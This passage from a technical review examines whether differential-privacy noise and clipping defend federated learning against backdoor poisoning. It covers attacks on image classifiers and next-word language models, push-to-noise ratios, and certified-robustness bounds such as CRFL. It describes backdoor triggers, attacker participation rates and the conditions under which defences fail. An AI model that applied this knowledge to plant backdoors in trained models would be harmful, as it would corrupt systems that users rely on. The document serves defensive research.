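The most direct test of noise used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are not in CIFAR-10. The attacker labelled them as trucks and again took part once every ten rounds. Ten honest clients also held some of these photographs with the correct label. Wang and colleagues tried several noise levels on the aggregated model and found that noise could stop the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on the whole test set and on ordinary airplanes. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than either. Wang and colleagues chart these effects and describe only their direction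 in the text.

This is a poor result for the honest clients with unusual photographs, because the noise that protects them from the attacker's label also makes the model worse at giving the correct label.

Wang and colleagues list noise levels (σ) of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, and assign all three to the CIFAR-10 task, apparently through a misprint. Noise at these levels is small in the attacker's direction but large overall. One client in a cohort of 10, with its update clipped to length 2, can move the average by 0.2, which is 100 times a σ of 0.002. The noise accumulated over ten rounds is about 0.006, a thirtieth of that shift. But their image network has about 9.2 million parameters, so a single round of noise has a total length of about 6, three times the longest possible average of clipped updates.

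Noise this small cannot mask the attacker's change to the model, so if it stops the backdoor, the backdoor is probably fragile. Honest clients in the Southwest experiment also had correctly labelled examples that could help repair the model. There is less reason to expect the noise to work when honest clients have no such examples.

Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in a hundred. They found that rare participation slowed the attack, but the attacker still gradually inserted the backdoor given enough rounds.

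### Small noise in recent evaluations

Researchers have since used weak differential privacy as a standard baseline, but they don't always mean the same procedure by it. Wang and colleagues, for example, add noise to the aggregated model and treat clipping as a separate defence. They describe Sun and colleagues' defence as adding noise to each client's model before averaging.

There is also less recent benchmark evidence than the method's popularity would suggest. *BackFed*, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, includes weak differential privacy in its survey of defences but reports no results for it. It does report results for clipping alone, which show how much attack success the noise would still have to remove. In these runs, which lasted 300 rounds, the attacker controlled 10% of all clients and attacked whenever the server picked one of them. The table gives the average attack success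 rate over the last 30 rounds. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: plain averaging | CIFAR-10: clipping | FEMNIST: plain averaging | FEMNIST: clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Patch divided among clients | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
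| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping helped substantially in only one of these ten comparisons. It did nothing against the rare inputs, as Wang and colleagues also found. Against an attacker who enlarged its updates in a single round, the same defence cut attack success from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on the handwriting data. Clipping lowered main-task accuracy on FEMNIST only slightly, from 74.8% to 73.3%. When a persistent attacker sends updates of ordinary length, clipping removes little from them, so any further protection has to come from the noise.

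Studies of attacks do not fill the gap. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of backdoor attacks that several malicious clients carry out together. Their overview names a defence based on differential privacy or its noise for only five of the studies. Another study tested fifteen defences, which the overview does not name individually.

Lian and colleagues' main finding also affects how to interpret tests of noise. In 875 controlled training runs, they found that most of the advantage of these attacks came from having more attackers. Earlier researchers had credited the attacks' strength to dividing the trigger among clients. Adding attackers raised the average attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

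This makes the number of malicious clients in each round essential for evaluating weak differential privacy. Most of the nineteen studies report only how many clients the attacker controls overall. A study of the FCBA attack, one of the five that tested noise, sampled 10 of 100 clients per round but did not report how many were malicious. Without that number, readers cannot work out how large the malicious clients' push on the model was compared with the noise.

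A broader review is consistent with this, though it does not assess small noise separately. In *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 200 papers. They say that existing defences, including differential privacy and limits on gradients, perform reasonably only against specific types of attack.

### Whether a fixed setting is a fair test

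A fixed σ is not the same defence in every experiment. The next table compares the largest change the attacker can make to the model with the noise along one direction, for a σ of 0.002, a clipping bound of 1 and one malicious client per round.

| Cohort size | Push on the average | Push divided by noise, noise on the average | Push divided by noise, noise on each update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
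| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 158 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 16 |

With the same setting, the push is 158 times as large as the noise in one case and half as large in another. Lowering σ to 0.0015 raises every ratio of push to noise by a third. The server's learning rate also affects the ratio if the noise is added to the finished model. Dao and colleagues use a rate of 0.1 for defences that have a server learning rate, which would shrink the push tenfold without changing the noise. The size of the model determines how much the same σ harms accuracy.

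A good argument for fixing σ before the test is that a real defender cannot measure the attack success rate, so it cannot adjust σ until the attack fails. Sun and colleagues could measure it because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A σ tuned to the test attack may work less well against other attacks.

That argument does not justify copying σ from another paper. The defender knows its cohort size, learning rate and model, can measure the accuracy lost to noise in runs without an attacker, and can often estimate the usual length of honest updates. It can use this information to choose C and σ before it sees any backdoor. If an experiment tunes the attack to its own setup but copies σ from elsewhere, the attacker gets an advantage it might not have in practice.

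Lian and colleagues show how much such an imbalance can affect comparisons between attacks. When they tuned the divided and undivided triggers equally, dividing the trigger changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, much less than adding attackers did. None of these studies tunes an attack and weak differential privacy equally.

Benchmarks only partly solve the problem. Dao and colleagues use common datasets and attack schedules, and train the model with each defence for a while before the attack begins, which lets client updates adjust to it. They otherwise try to follow the original settings of each defence. They also found errors in the published code of several attacks, and correcting one of them made that attack much less effective. A defence can therefore appear to fail because of an unsuitable setting or a fault in the test.

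A fairer test would set C and σ from clean runs, allow a stated loss of main-task accuracy, and then let the attacker adapt to those values. It would try several noise levels, since the Southwest experiment shows that more noise can stop a backdoor that less noise does not. It would also report where the noise is added and how many malicious clients take part in each round. If a defence fails at a single σ taken from earlier work, we learn that this setting was too weak for that attack, but little about how much accuracy would be lost with enough noise to stop it.

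## Noise calibrated to a privacy guarantee

In central and local differential privacy, the defender decides how strong a privacy guarantee (ε) the clients should have and computes the noise level from that, so any protection against backdoors is a side effect. With weak differential privacy, the defender picks the noise level first and accepts whatever ε results.

### Central differential privacy, step by step

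Two groups independently published much the same algorithm in 2017. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, used it to train digit classifiers, and McMahan and colleagues used it for next-word prediction. One round has six steps:

1. The server picks clients at random. McMahan and colleagues include each client independently with probability q, so the cohort size varies around an expected value n.
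2. Each chosen client trains on its own data and computes its update.
3. Clipping shortens every update to length C at most. Geyer and colleagues reset C each round to the median length of the updates, which cannot exceed the longest honest update while malicious clients are in the minority.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and divides by the expected cohort size n. One client then changes the average by at most C/n. Dividing by the actual cohort size would double this bound, because a missing client would also change the divisor.
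5. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = zC/n to every parameter of the average, and adds the result to the model.
6. A program called a privacy accountant recalculates the total ε and δ. Training stops once they reach a preset limit.

The privacy limit can end training early. Geyer and colleagues fixed ε at 8 and stopped when δ reached a threshold. With 100 clients in total, their best run lasted 11 rounds, and with 10,000 clients it lasted 412.

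Selecting clients at random makes the total privacy loss grow far more slowly than it would if the losses from each round were simply added. For a million clients, with 10,000 selected per round and z = 1, McMahan and colleagues calculate an ε of 1.73 after one round, 2.08 after 100, 3.06 after 1,000 and 8.49 after 10,000. Each client joins only about 1% of the rounds, and an observer doesn't know which ones.

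This calculation doesn't fit the many backdoor experiments that include a malicious client in every round. If it is always the same client, the server is not choosing clients at random. If the clients differ, the attacker controls a group, and the guarantee is weaker for a group than for a single client.

Central differential privacy protects all the data of one client against anyone who sees the resulting models. Clients have to trust the server, which receives their updates without noise and could leave the noise out. This is not a drawback in a defence against backdoors, because the server is the defender. However, the server has to clip the updates itself, but in the pseudocode by McMahan and colleagues each client clips its own.

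### The ratio of push to noise

Calibrated noise makes the comparison between an attacker's push and the noise very simple. If m malicious clients send the same update at the full length C, they move the average by mC/n. Along that direction the noise has standard deviation zC/n. The ratio is

(mC/n) / (zC/n) = m/z.

The clipping bound and the cohort size both cancel out of the ratio of the attacker's push to the noise. A tighter bound shrinks the push and the noise by the same factor, so the noise hides the push no better. A tighter bound can still stop a backdoor that needs to move the model by a certain amount, but that protection comes from the clipping.

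The effect of a larger cohort depends on how the number of malicious clients changes. If m stays at 1, the ratio stays at 1/z for any cohort size, while both the push and the noise shrink relative to the update the honest clients have in common. This is the favourable case, and the smaller relative noise is also why large cohorts can provide privacy with little loss of accuracy.

If the malicious share of clients stays fixed, a larger cohort weakens the defence at a given z. Suppose 1% of clients are malicious and z = 1. A cohort of 100 contains one malicious client on average, whose push equals the noise. A cohort of 1,000 contains ten, and their joint push is ten times the noise. To match that push, the server would need z = 10, which puts noise of 10C/1,000, or C/100, on the averaged update, the same as in the cohort of 100. For a malicious share f, matching the push always takes noise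 of fC on the averaged update, so enlarging the cohort does not reduce the loss of accuracy.

Repeated pushes over T rounds still raise the ratio by a factor of √T if honest training doesn't undo any of them. With one malicious client in each of 300 rounds and z = 2.5, the ratio reaches about 7.

### Local noise

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares central noise with local noise. In the local version, each chosen client trains with DP-SGD, clipping its own gradients and adding noise to them, and the server averages the resulting models as usual.

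With local noise, the guarantee covers single training examples, and clients do not have to trust the server to add noise. But as a defence against backdoors, local noise relies on malicious clients to clip and add noise, and an attacker with full control of a device can skip both steps.

If an attacker does follow the procedure, clipping the gradients also limits the whole update, but only loosely. In the digit experiment by Naseri and colleagues, a client has 100 images and makes five passes in batches of 20, which is 25 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient clipping bound of C = 5, each step moves the model by at most 0.5, apart from the noise. The total is at most 12.5, which is two and a half times the bound of 5 that the researchers used for clipping whole updates.

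The local and central values of ε are not comparable, because the local value applies to one image and the central value applies to everything a client contributes. Naseri and colleagues add that converting one into the other gives a bound too loose to be useful.

### What Naseri and colleagues measured

Naseri and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on four tasks, each for 300 rounds, and averaged the results over five runs. Every round included one malicious client.

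On EMNIST digits, 2,400 clients held 100 images each and the server picked 24 per round. Having one attacker among the 24 in every round is equivalent to controlling about 4% of all clients. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image as a zero. Naseri and colleagues describe this setting as a reproduction of Sun and colleagues' experiment, but the backdoor is different. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the target images, whereas here no honest client has a reason to hold images with the trigger.

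On CIFAR-10, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker labelled red cars as cats. On Reddit comments, it picked about 10 of 51,548 users, and the attacker wanted a next-word model to complete three sentences about London with chosen words. The table gives attack success, with main-task accuracy in brackets. The Reddit ranges cover the three sentences, and a dash in brackets means the paper shows the accuracy only in a chart.

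| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% (92%) | 90% (84%) | 78–83% (19%) |
| Clipping, tighter bound | 7% (90%), C = 3 | 26% (–), C = 10 | 60–70% (20%), C = 10 |
| Clipping, looser bound | 37% (90%), C = 5 | | |
| Weak noise | 16% (90%), C = 5 | 14% (–), C = 10 | 55–60% (17%), C = 10 |
| Central, smaller ε | 6% (78%), ε = 3, C = 3 | 8% (78%), ε = 2.8, C = 10 | 39–50% (16%), ε = 1.2, C = 10 |
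| Central, larger ε | 38% (83%), ε = 8, C = 5 | 48% (82%), ε = 6, C = 15 | |
| Local, smaller ε | 10% (62% or 69%), ε = 3 | 10% (67%), ε = 2.5 | 43–55% (15%), ε = 1.7 |
| Local, larger ε | 47% (82%), ε = 7.5 | 43% (79%), ε = 7 | |

Naseri and colleagues report two accuracies for local noise at ε = 3 on EMNIST. They give 62% when comparing it with weak noise and in their conclusions, but 69% when comparing it with ε = 7.5. At either accuracy, the classifier misclassifies about a third of the digits.

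### Whether formal noise defends better

Naseri and colleagues conclude that central and local differential privacy defend better than clipping or weak noise, though they reduce accuracy by varying amounts. On EMNIST this holds only for the smaller values of ε. Weak noise does better there than central differential privacy at ε = 8, with attack success of 16% rather than 38% and accuracy of about 90% rather than 83%.

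The clipping bounds explain most of the difference between the two central runs. The run at ε = 3 used C = 3, and clipping at 3 alone cut attack success to 7% at about 90% accuracy. Adding noise reduced attack success by only one more percentage point and lowered accuracy by twelve. The run at ε = 8 used C = 5, and clipping at 5 alone left attack success at 37%. Adding noise there did not reduce attack success further and lowered accuracy by seven points. In their introduction, Naseri and colleagues compare central noise at ε = 3 with clipping at the looser bound of 5, which makes the noise look much more useful than it was.

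Differences between 6%, 7% and 10% also mean little so close to the chance level of a test with ten classes.

Weak noise protected better than central noise at ε = 8, although it was smaller. If noise worked by masking malicious updates, the larger noise should have protected better. Both defences use a bound of 5, so one malicious client among 24 could move the average by up to 0.208 in either. The central noise, at z = 1, has a standard deviation as large as that shift. Naseri and colleagues say they added the weak noise to each update, and they call 0.025 its variance but write it as σ, the usual symbol for standard deviation. After averaging over 24 clients, the shift is 6.5 times the standard deviation of the weak noise if 0.025 is the variance, and 41 times if 0.025 is the standard deviation.

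Formal noise does better on the other two tasks. On CIFAR-10 with a clipping bound of C = 10, central noise cut attack success from 26% to 8%, while weak noise cut it to 14%. In the looser central run, at ε = 6, attack success rose to 48%, but the clipping bound was also raised to 15, so comparing the two central runs again mixes the effects of clipping and noise.

The Reddit runs are the cleanest comparison because clipping, weak noise and central noise all used a bound of 10. Compared with clipping alone, central noise lowered attack success by about 20 points for each sentence, and weak noise lowered it by 5 to 10. Accuracy fell from 20% to 17% with weak noise and to 16% with central noise. This is the paper's best support for its main claim, although the backdoor still worked 39% to 50% of the time.

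The fourth task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make the model classify tweets containing "I feel great" as negative. The attack succeeded 95% of the time without a defence, 43% with clipping, 35% with weak noise, 20% with local noise at ε = 1.9 and 15% with central noise at ε = 2.2. But accuracy fell from around 80% to 58% with the local noise and 55% with the central noise. That is hardly better than random guessing, so the low attack success is of little value.

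### More malicious clients

In a second set of experiments, Naseri and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients. On EMNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 100 clients and included all of them in every round. On the two text tasks, the server picked 100 clients per round.

With 10 malicious clients, central noise cut attack success on EMNIST from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 58% to 30%, with accuracy at 79%. Local noise, which the malicious clients also applied, did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, with attack success at 36% and accuracy at 78%. With 30 malicious clients on EMNIST, local noise cut attack success from 97% to 35% and accuracy from 96% to 70%.

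Weak noise was much less useful once half of the clients were malicious. On EMNIST, it gave 42% attack success and 84% accuracy, compared with 47% and 91% for clipping alone. On CIFAR-10, it gave 60% attack success and 75% accuracy, compared with 68% and 78% for clipping alone. On the tweets, with 30% of clients malicious, attack success was about 57% with weak noise and 35% with central noise, but accuracy with central noise was again low, at about 60%.

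Two pairs of runs, though not controlled experiments, come close to testing the effect of a larger cohort when the malicious share stays fixed. The larger cohort did not help in either pair. On CIFAR-10, one of 10 clients was malicious in the first series and 10 of 100 in the second. If the noise multiplier stayed at 1.4, m/z rose from 0.7 to 7. Attack success under central noise rose from 8% to 30%, even though the undefended attack was weaker in the larger cohort (58% against 90%). On Reddit, the malicious share was also about 10% in both series. Attack success there barely changed, from 39–50% in the small cohort to 42–50% in the large one, although m/z should have risen tenfold.

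### How much noise the runs contained

The stated privacy levels are hard to reconcile with the listed settings. A noise multiplier of 1.0 is paired with ε = 8 on EMNIST, 6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on Reddit. The share of clients chosen per round should cause some differences, but a larger share should give a larger ε, and CIFAR-10 has a lower ε than EMNIST despite a share of 10% rather than 1%. The CIFAR-10 run may have stopped early when its privacy budget ran out, but the EMNIST figure is still too high. For the same multiplier and a 1% share, McMahan and colleagues calculate an ε of only 3.06 after 1,000 rounds, at a stricter δ.

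The second series has the opposite problem, because every client takes part in every round and random selection no longer strengthens the guarantee. A noise multiplier of 2.5 over 300 rounds then gives an ε of roughly 50, but Naseri and colleagues still state ε = 3. Their list of settings does not separate the two series, so they may have used more noise in the second.

The Reddit runs by Naseri and colleagues probably contained less noise than their settings imply, in which case the true ε is larger than the stated one. With C = 10, about 10 clients per round and z = 1, the noise on the average should have a standard deviation of about 1. McMahan and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 0.2 destroyed the accuracy of a next-word model with 1.35 million parameters. Naseri and colleagues used a model with 10 million parameters, yet its accuracy fell only from 20% to 16%. The published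 pseudocode does not explain the discrepancy, because it divides zC by the selection probability and leaves out the number of clients, which would make the noise even larger.

The attack success and accuracy were still measured at some level of noise, but ε does not reliably indicate that level. Reporting the multiplier, the cohort size and the number of malicious clients would let readers calculate m/z. *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025), which combines privacy noise with defences against other poisoning attacks, reports the multiplier because ε depends on how the server samples. In its set-up, a multiplier of 1 corresponds to ε = 4.5.

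### What the formal guarantee adds

The stronger argument for calibrated noise is that it also protects privacy. Naseri and colleagues tested membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. With four clients training on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a malicious client that interfered with training guessed correctly 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Clipping reduced this only to 74% and weak noise to 71%. Local noise at ε = 8.6 reduced it to 55% and central noise at ε = 5.8 to 52%. The model's accuracy fell from 82% to 76% with weak noise, 68% with local noise and 69% with central noise.

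The protection did not extend to properties shared by many of a client's records. In a test with 10 clients and photographs of faces, the attacker tried to infer race from the updates of a model that classified gender. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.87 without noise and 0.85 with central noise at ε = 8.1. At ε = 4.7, the model's accuracy at classifying gender dropped from 89% to 57%.

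*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a different group, supports part of the backdoor result. In its test on handwritten digits, local noise at ε = 1 substantially lowered attack success when all clients applied it, including the fifth that were malicious. The study did not test central noise.

Federated training of large language models becomes unstable at much lower noise levels. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of backdoors planted by a dishonest server, the largest noise multiplier at which training stayed stable was 10⁻⁴, which the study describes as a light perturbation and not a practical privacy defence. If a server added noise to the average at that multiplier, one malicious client could shift the average by up to 10,000 times the noise's standard deviation.

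## Guarantees against a bounded attack

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction, or have an effect above a stated level. Experiments show only how a defence performs against the attacks that researchers tried.

Noisy federated training can support two kinds of certificate. A privacy certificate follows from central differential privacy and holds when the attacker controls a limited number of clients, whatever updates they send. A smoothing certificate comes from adding noise to the model itself and taking a vote among the noisy copies' predictions. It holds when the attacker makes limited changes to its training examples, and it also assumes that the attacker trains and acts in a particular way.

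### From privacy to a certified prediction

Suppose that training satisfies client-level differential privacy with δ = 0. The server trains a model and uses it to classify one test input. Training is random, so the predicted class may vary between runs. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class, A, and pB that of the runner-up, B. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee covers these predictions as well as the model.

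Now let an attacker take over k clients, one at a time. Each takeover changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k takeovers change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). Researchers call this rule group privacy. In the worst case, the probability of A falls to e^(−kε) · pA and the probability of B rises to e^(kε) · pB. Class A stays ahead if

e^(−kε) · pA > e^(kε) · pB, which means k < ln(pA/pB) / (2ε).

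For example, take pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, so that ln(pA/pB) is about 2.2.

| ε | ln(pA/pB) / (2ε) | Malicious clients covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0 |

At ε = 3, the rule covers even one client only if A is more than 400 times as likely as B. Naseri and colleagues mostly used an ε between about 1 and 8 in their backdoor experiments, so the rule certifies almost nothing at the upper end of that range.

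The rule is also very hard to satisfy in a large system. If an attacker controls 1% of 10,000 clients, k is 100, and the same prediction requires an ε below 0.011.

The server cannot observe what training would have produced without the attacker. But the bound holds in both directions, so if A leads by a large enough margin in training that may include an attack, A would also have won without the attack. Here "without the attack" means that the k clients were honest if ε is defined for swapping one client's data for other data, or absent if ε is defined for adding or removing a client.

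### The effect of δ

Gaussian noise never gives δ = 0, so the rule needs an extra term. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, prove that the prediction stays the same if

k < (1/2ε) · ln[ (pA(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (pB(e^ε − 1) + δ) ].

In this version, pA and pB are the model's average confidence in each class over all possible training runs. When δ = 0, the formula reduces to the simpler one.

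The term δ also puts a ceiling on k. Even if the model is always completely confident, with pA = 1 and pB = 0, k cannot exceed

(1/2ε) · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/δ).

For 200 clients, Xie and colleagues use δ = 0.0029, which is not much smaller than 1/200. At ε = 0.5, the ceiling on the number of malicious clients is then 5.4, so no prediction can be certified against six.

The guarantee covers the most clients at an intermediate ε, which differs from task to task. When ε is large, the condition is impossible to meet, but reducing ε requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence and brings pA closer to pB.

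### A limit on the attack's effect

The same reasoning can limit how well an attack works on average, without certifying individual predictions. Let J be the attacker's expected cost when nobody attacks. For a backdoor, this can be the model's average loss on triggered inputs that carry the attacker's label, so a lower cost means a more successful attack. If the cost always lies between 0 and J_max, then k malicious clients can reduce it to no less than

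J′ ≥ e^(−kε) · J − δ · J_max · (1 − e^(−kε)) / (e^ε − 1).

Ma, Zhu and Hsu first proved a bound of this kind for centralised training in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, where k is the number of altered training examples. Xie and colleagues extended the bound to whole clients and added an upper bound on the cost.

With δ = 0, an attacker needs at least ln(τ)/ε clients to divide its cost by τ. At ε = 0.5, it needs at least two clients to halve the cost and at least five to cut it tenfold. At ε = 3, the bound does not rule out a tenfold cut by a single client.

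To test the bound, Xie and colleagues attacked privately trained models and compared the damage with the maximum the bound allows. The two were close when there were few malicious clients, and closer when the attackers poisoned all of their data. With many malicious clients, the damage was far below that maximum. Enlarging the malicious updates by a factor of 50 or 100 made little difference, because clipping shrank them again.

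In these tests, a smaller ε always raised the proven minimum cost, but the certificate for individual predictions got worse once ε was too small. The cost bound can therefore be strongest when the model is least useful. On a handwritten digit task with only two classes, reducing ε from 1.27 to 0.43 strengthened the bound but lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 89.0%.

### Estimating the probabilities

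Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so Xie and colleagues estimated them by repeating the whole training process. They ran it 1,000 times for each setting to certify predictions and 100 times to test the cost bound.

An estimate from a limited number of runs could be too favourable, so a sound certificate has to allow for error. Xie and colleagues use a standard inequality, which for 99% confidence requires subtracting √(ln(100)/(2 × runs)) from the estimate of pA and adding the same amount to the estimate of pB. With 1,000 runs the correction is 0.048, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.852 and 0.148. At ε = 0.5, this reduces the number of clients covered from two to one, and covering two clients again would take more than 6,000 runs. With a single run the correction is larger than 1, so no certificate is possible.

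Every run also adds to the privacy loss, so 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 add up to ε = 630. Xie and colleagues reduce the total to about ε = 10 by using 70 runs at ε = 0.145. On an image task, this compromise gave a guarantee against up to four malicious clients, with 80% confidence.

### Certified accuracy in experiments

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers at least k malicious clients. Xie and colleagues measured it mainly on two-class tasks with very short training. The table gives the ε at which they could cover the largest number of malicious clients.

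| Task | Clients (per round) | Rounds | Best ε | Accuracy at that ε | Accuracy without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | 200 (20) | 3 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Photograph of an airplane or a bird | 200 (40) | 1 | 0.145 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Positive or negative tweet | 805 (10) | 3 | 0.224 | about 55% | 64.3% |

Only the digit classifier remained useful at its best setting. The tweet classifier was hardly better than random guessing. The photograph classifier lost more than 17 percentage points, even though Xie and colleagues started with a network they had already trained without privacy on a related dataset.

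On the digits, the certificates covered at most about four malicious clients out of 200, or 2%, at an ε of 0.63. At that ε, δ limits the number to 4.5, so a more confident model could not have done better. Xie and colleagues also report about five clients at an ε near 0.4, which does not fit their statement that 0.63 covers the most.

When data differed more between clients, the model became less confident and the certificates covered fewer malicious clients. Four clipping methods gave different certificates at the same ε, and none was best on every task. On tasks with ten classes, Xie and colleagues had to allow a larger ε to keep reasonable accuracy, and the certificates covered relatively few clients.

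Another test on airplanes and birds compared the certificates with real attacks, including a backdoor in which malicious clients multiplied their updates by 100.

| ε | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy, 2 malicious | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 10 malicious | Measured accuracy, backdoor attack by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 87.0% |
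| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | 86.8% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 84.2% |

Certified accuracy was zero against ten malicious clients, but their attack barely lowered the model's accuracy. The same attack cut accuracy from 88.1% to 51.2% under ordinary averaging. The lack of a certificate is therefore not evidence that an attack works. With δ = 0.0029, the upper limit on k, the number of malicious clients a certificate can cover, is 7.6 at ε = 0.32 and lower at the other settings, so no prediction could have been certified against ten clients, however well the model resisted them.

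The measured accuracy is not a guarantee either. Xie and colleagues note that stronger attacks or tighter proofs could close the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy. Their comparison also reports accuracy, not attack success rate. Taking the median of each parameter instead of the average also withstood this attack, keeping accuracy at 87.6% with ten malicious clients and no noise.

The certificate also works for local noise, where k counts poisoned examples instead of clients, but it then assumes that malicious clients follow the training procedure and tamper only with their data. On the digits at an ε of about 0.4, it covered about 12 poisoned images. Central noise gives a much stronger certificate at the same ε, covering about five whole clients, which held about 1,250 images by Xie and colleagues' count.

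### Smoothing the model's parameters

An earlier paper with the same first author avoids training hundreds of models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, train one model and apply the noise to its parameters. The name stands for certifiably robust federated learning, and the method has five steps:

1. In every round, all clients train and send updates. The server averages them and adds the result to the model.
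2. The server clips the whole model, instead of single updates, to a length of at most ρ.
3. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends out the noisy model for the next round. After the last round, it clips the model without adding noise.
4. To make predictions, the server creates 1,000 copies of the final model, adds fresh noise to each, and lets them vote. It uses the same copies for every input.
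5. If the winning class's lead could be due to chance, the server abstains. Otherwise, it calculates a certified radius. The vote would have been the same without the attack as long as the attacker changed each poisoned example by less than this distance.

A malicious client can therefore still enlarge its update. The proof handles this by including the enlargement in the size of the attack. Suppose that m malicious clients attack in the same way. Each one

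- has weight a in the average,
- enlarges its update by a factor g,
- trains for t steps with learning rate h,
- poisons a share r of each batch, and
- changes each poisoned example by a distance d.

Let L limit how fast the training gradient can change as an example changes. The proof then treats the attack as a push on the model of size

s = 2m · a · g · t · h · r · L · d.

It compares the final noisy model with the one that training without the attack would have produced. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Right after the attack the divergence is at most s²/(2σ²), or half the square of the push-to-noise ratio. Each later round without an attack multiplies this limit by

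2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1,

which is the probability that a standard normal draw lies between −ρ/σ and ρ/σ.

The second half of the proof concerns the vote. If pA and pB are now the vote shares of the two leading classes, the winner stays the same as long as the divergence is no larger than

−ln(1 − (√pA − √pB)²).

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for d gives the certified radius, which is proportional to σ and inversely proportional to m.

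With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and no clean rounds after the attack, the push can be at most 1.01 times the noise. A unanimous vote raises the limit only to 1.23 times the noise, because Xie and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 1,000 copies and correct each share for a possible error of 0.059. Both limits are close to the condition that the noise be about as large as the push. In most of the small-noise experiments the push was many times larger than the noise, so a proof of this kind could not have covered them.

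### The attacker that CRFL assumes

The CRFL theorem depends on several assumptions, and most of them restrict the attacker:

- **One attack.** Each malicious client attacks once, all of them in the same round, and they train honestly in every other round. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to attacks at fixed intervals by treating each interval in turn.
- **Ordinary training on poisoned data.** Malicious clients train in the usual way on partly poisoned batches and then enlarge the result. The proof does not cover a client that sends an arbitrary update. The radius also depends on g, t, h and r, which a real server would not know.
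- **A convex, smooth loss.** This holds for logistic regression, a model with a single layer, but generally not for deep neural networks. The experiments use only logistic regression.
- **A known limit L.** Xie and colleagues derive L for logistic regression when the attacker changes the inputs and leaves the labels alone. They use this value in their experiments, although a backdoor normally changes the labels too.

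The privacy certificate needs none of these assumptions, but it requires either heavy noise or few malicious clients.

Xie and colleagues point out that, under the theorem, the radius would become infinite after infinitely many clean rounds, because every clean round shrinks the divergence. This has little practical value. The radius grows at a rate that depends on ρ/σ, and a hundred clean rounds enlarge it about tenfold at ρ/σ = 2, by 14% at ρ/σ = 3, and by almost nothing at ρ/σ = 5.

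A ratio as low as 3 would also ruin the model. A one-layer classifier that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes has 7,850 parameters, and noise at a third of ρ on each of them has a total length of almost 30 times ρ. In line with this, Xie and colleagues found that longer training did not increase the largest radius they could certify, which they attributed to numerical issues.

### How large an attack CRFL covers

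Xie and colleagues measured CRFL's certified accuracy on loan records and two sets of handwritten characters. More noise during training increased the certified radius but lowered accuracy. Adding malicious clients, poisoning a larger share of the data and scaling up the malicious updates more all reduced the radius, as the theorem implies. Increasing the total number of clients increased it, because each attacker had less weight in the average. The radius became very large when the server used an averaging method that gives outliers little weight.

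A later paper, *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), compares CRFL numerically with several alternatives. Some of the radii it lists are negative, which is impossible for a distance, but they fit the theorem exactly if read as base-10 logarithms. The CRFL results below are converted on that basis.

| Clients | Malicious clients | Certified radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
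| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 0.53 | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.42 | 71.6% | 68.8% |

Nearly all correct predictions remain certified at these distances, even when 40% of clients are malicious, but the distances are small. For comparison, turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

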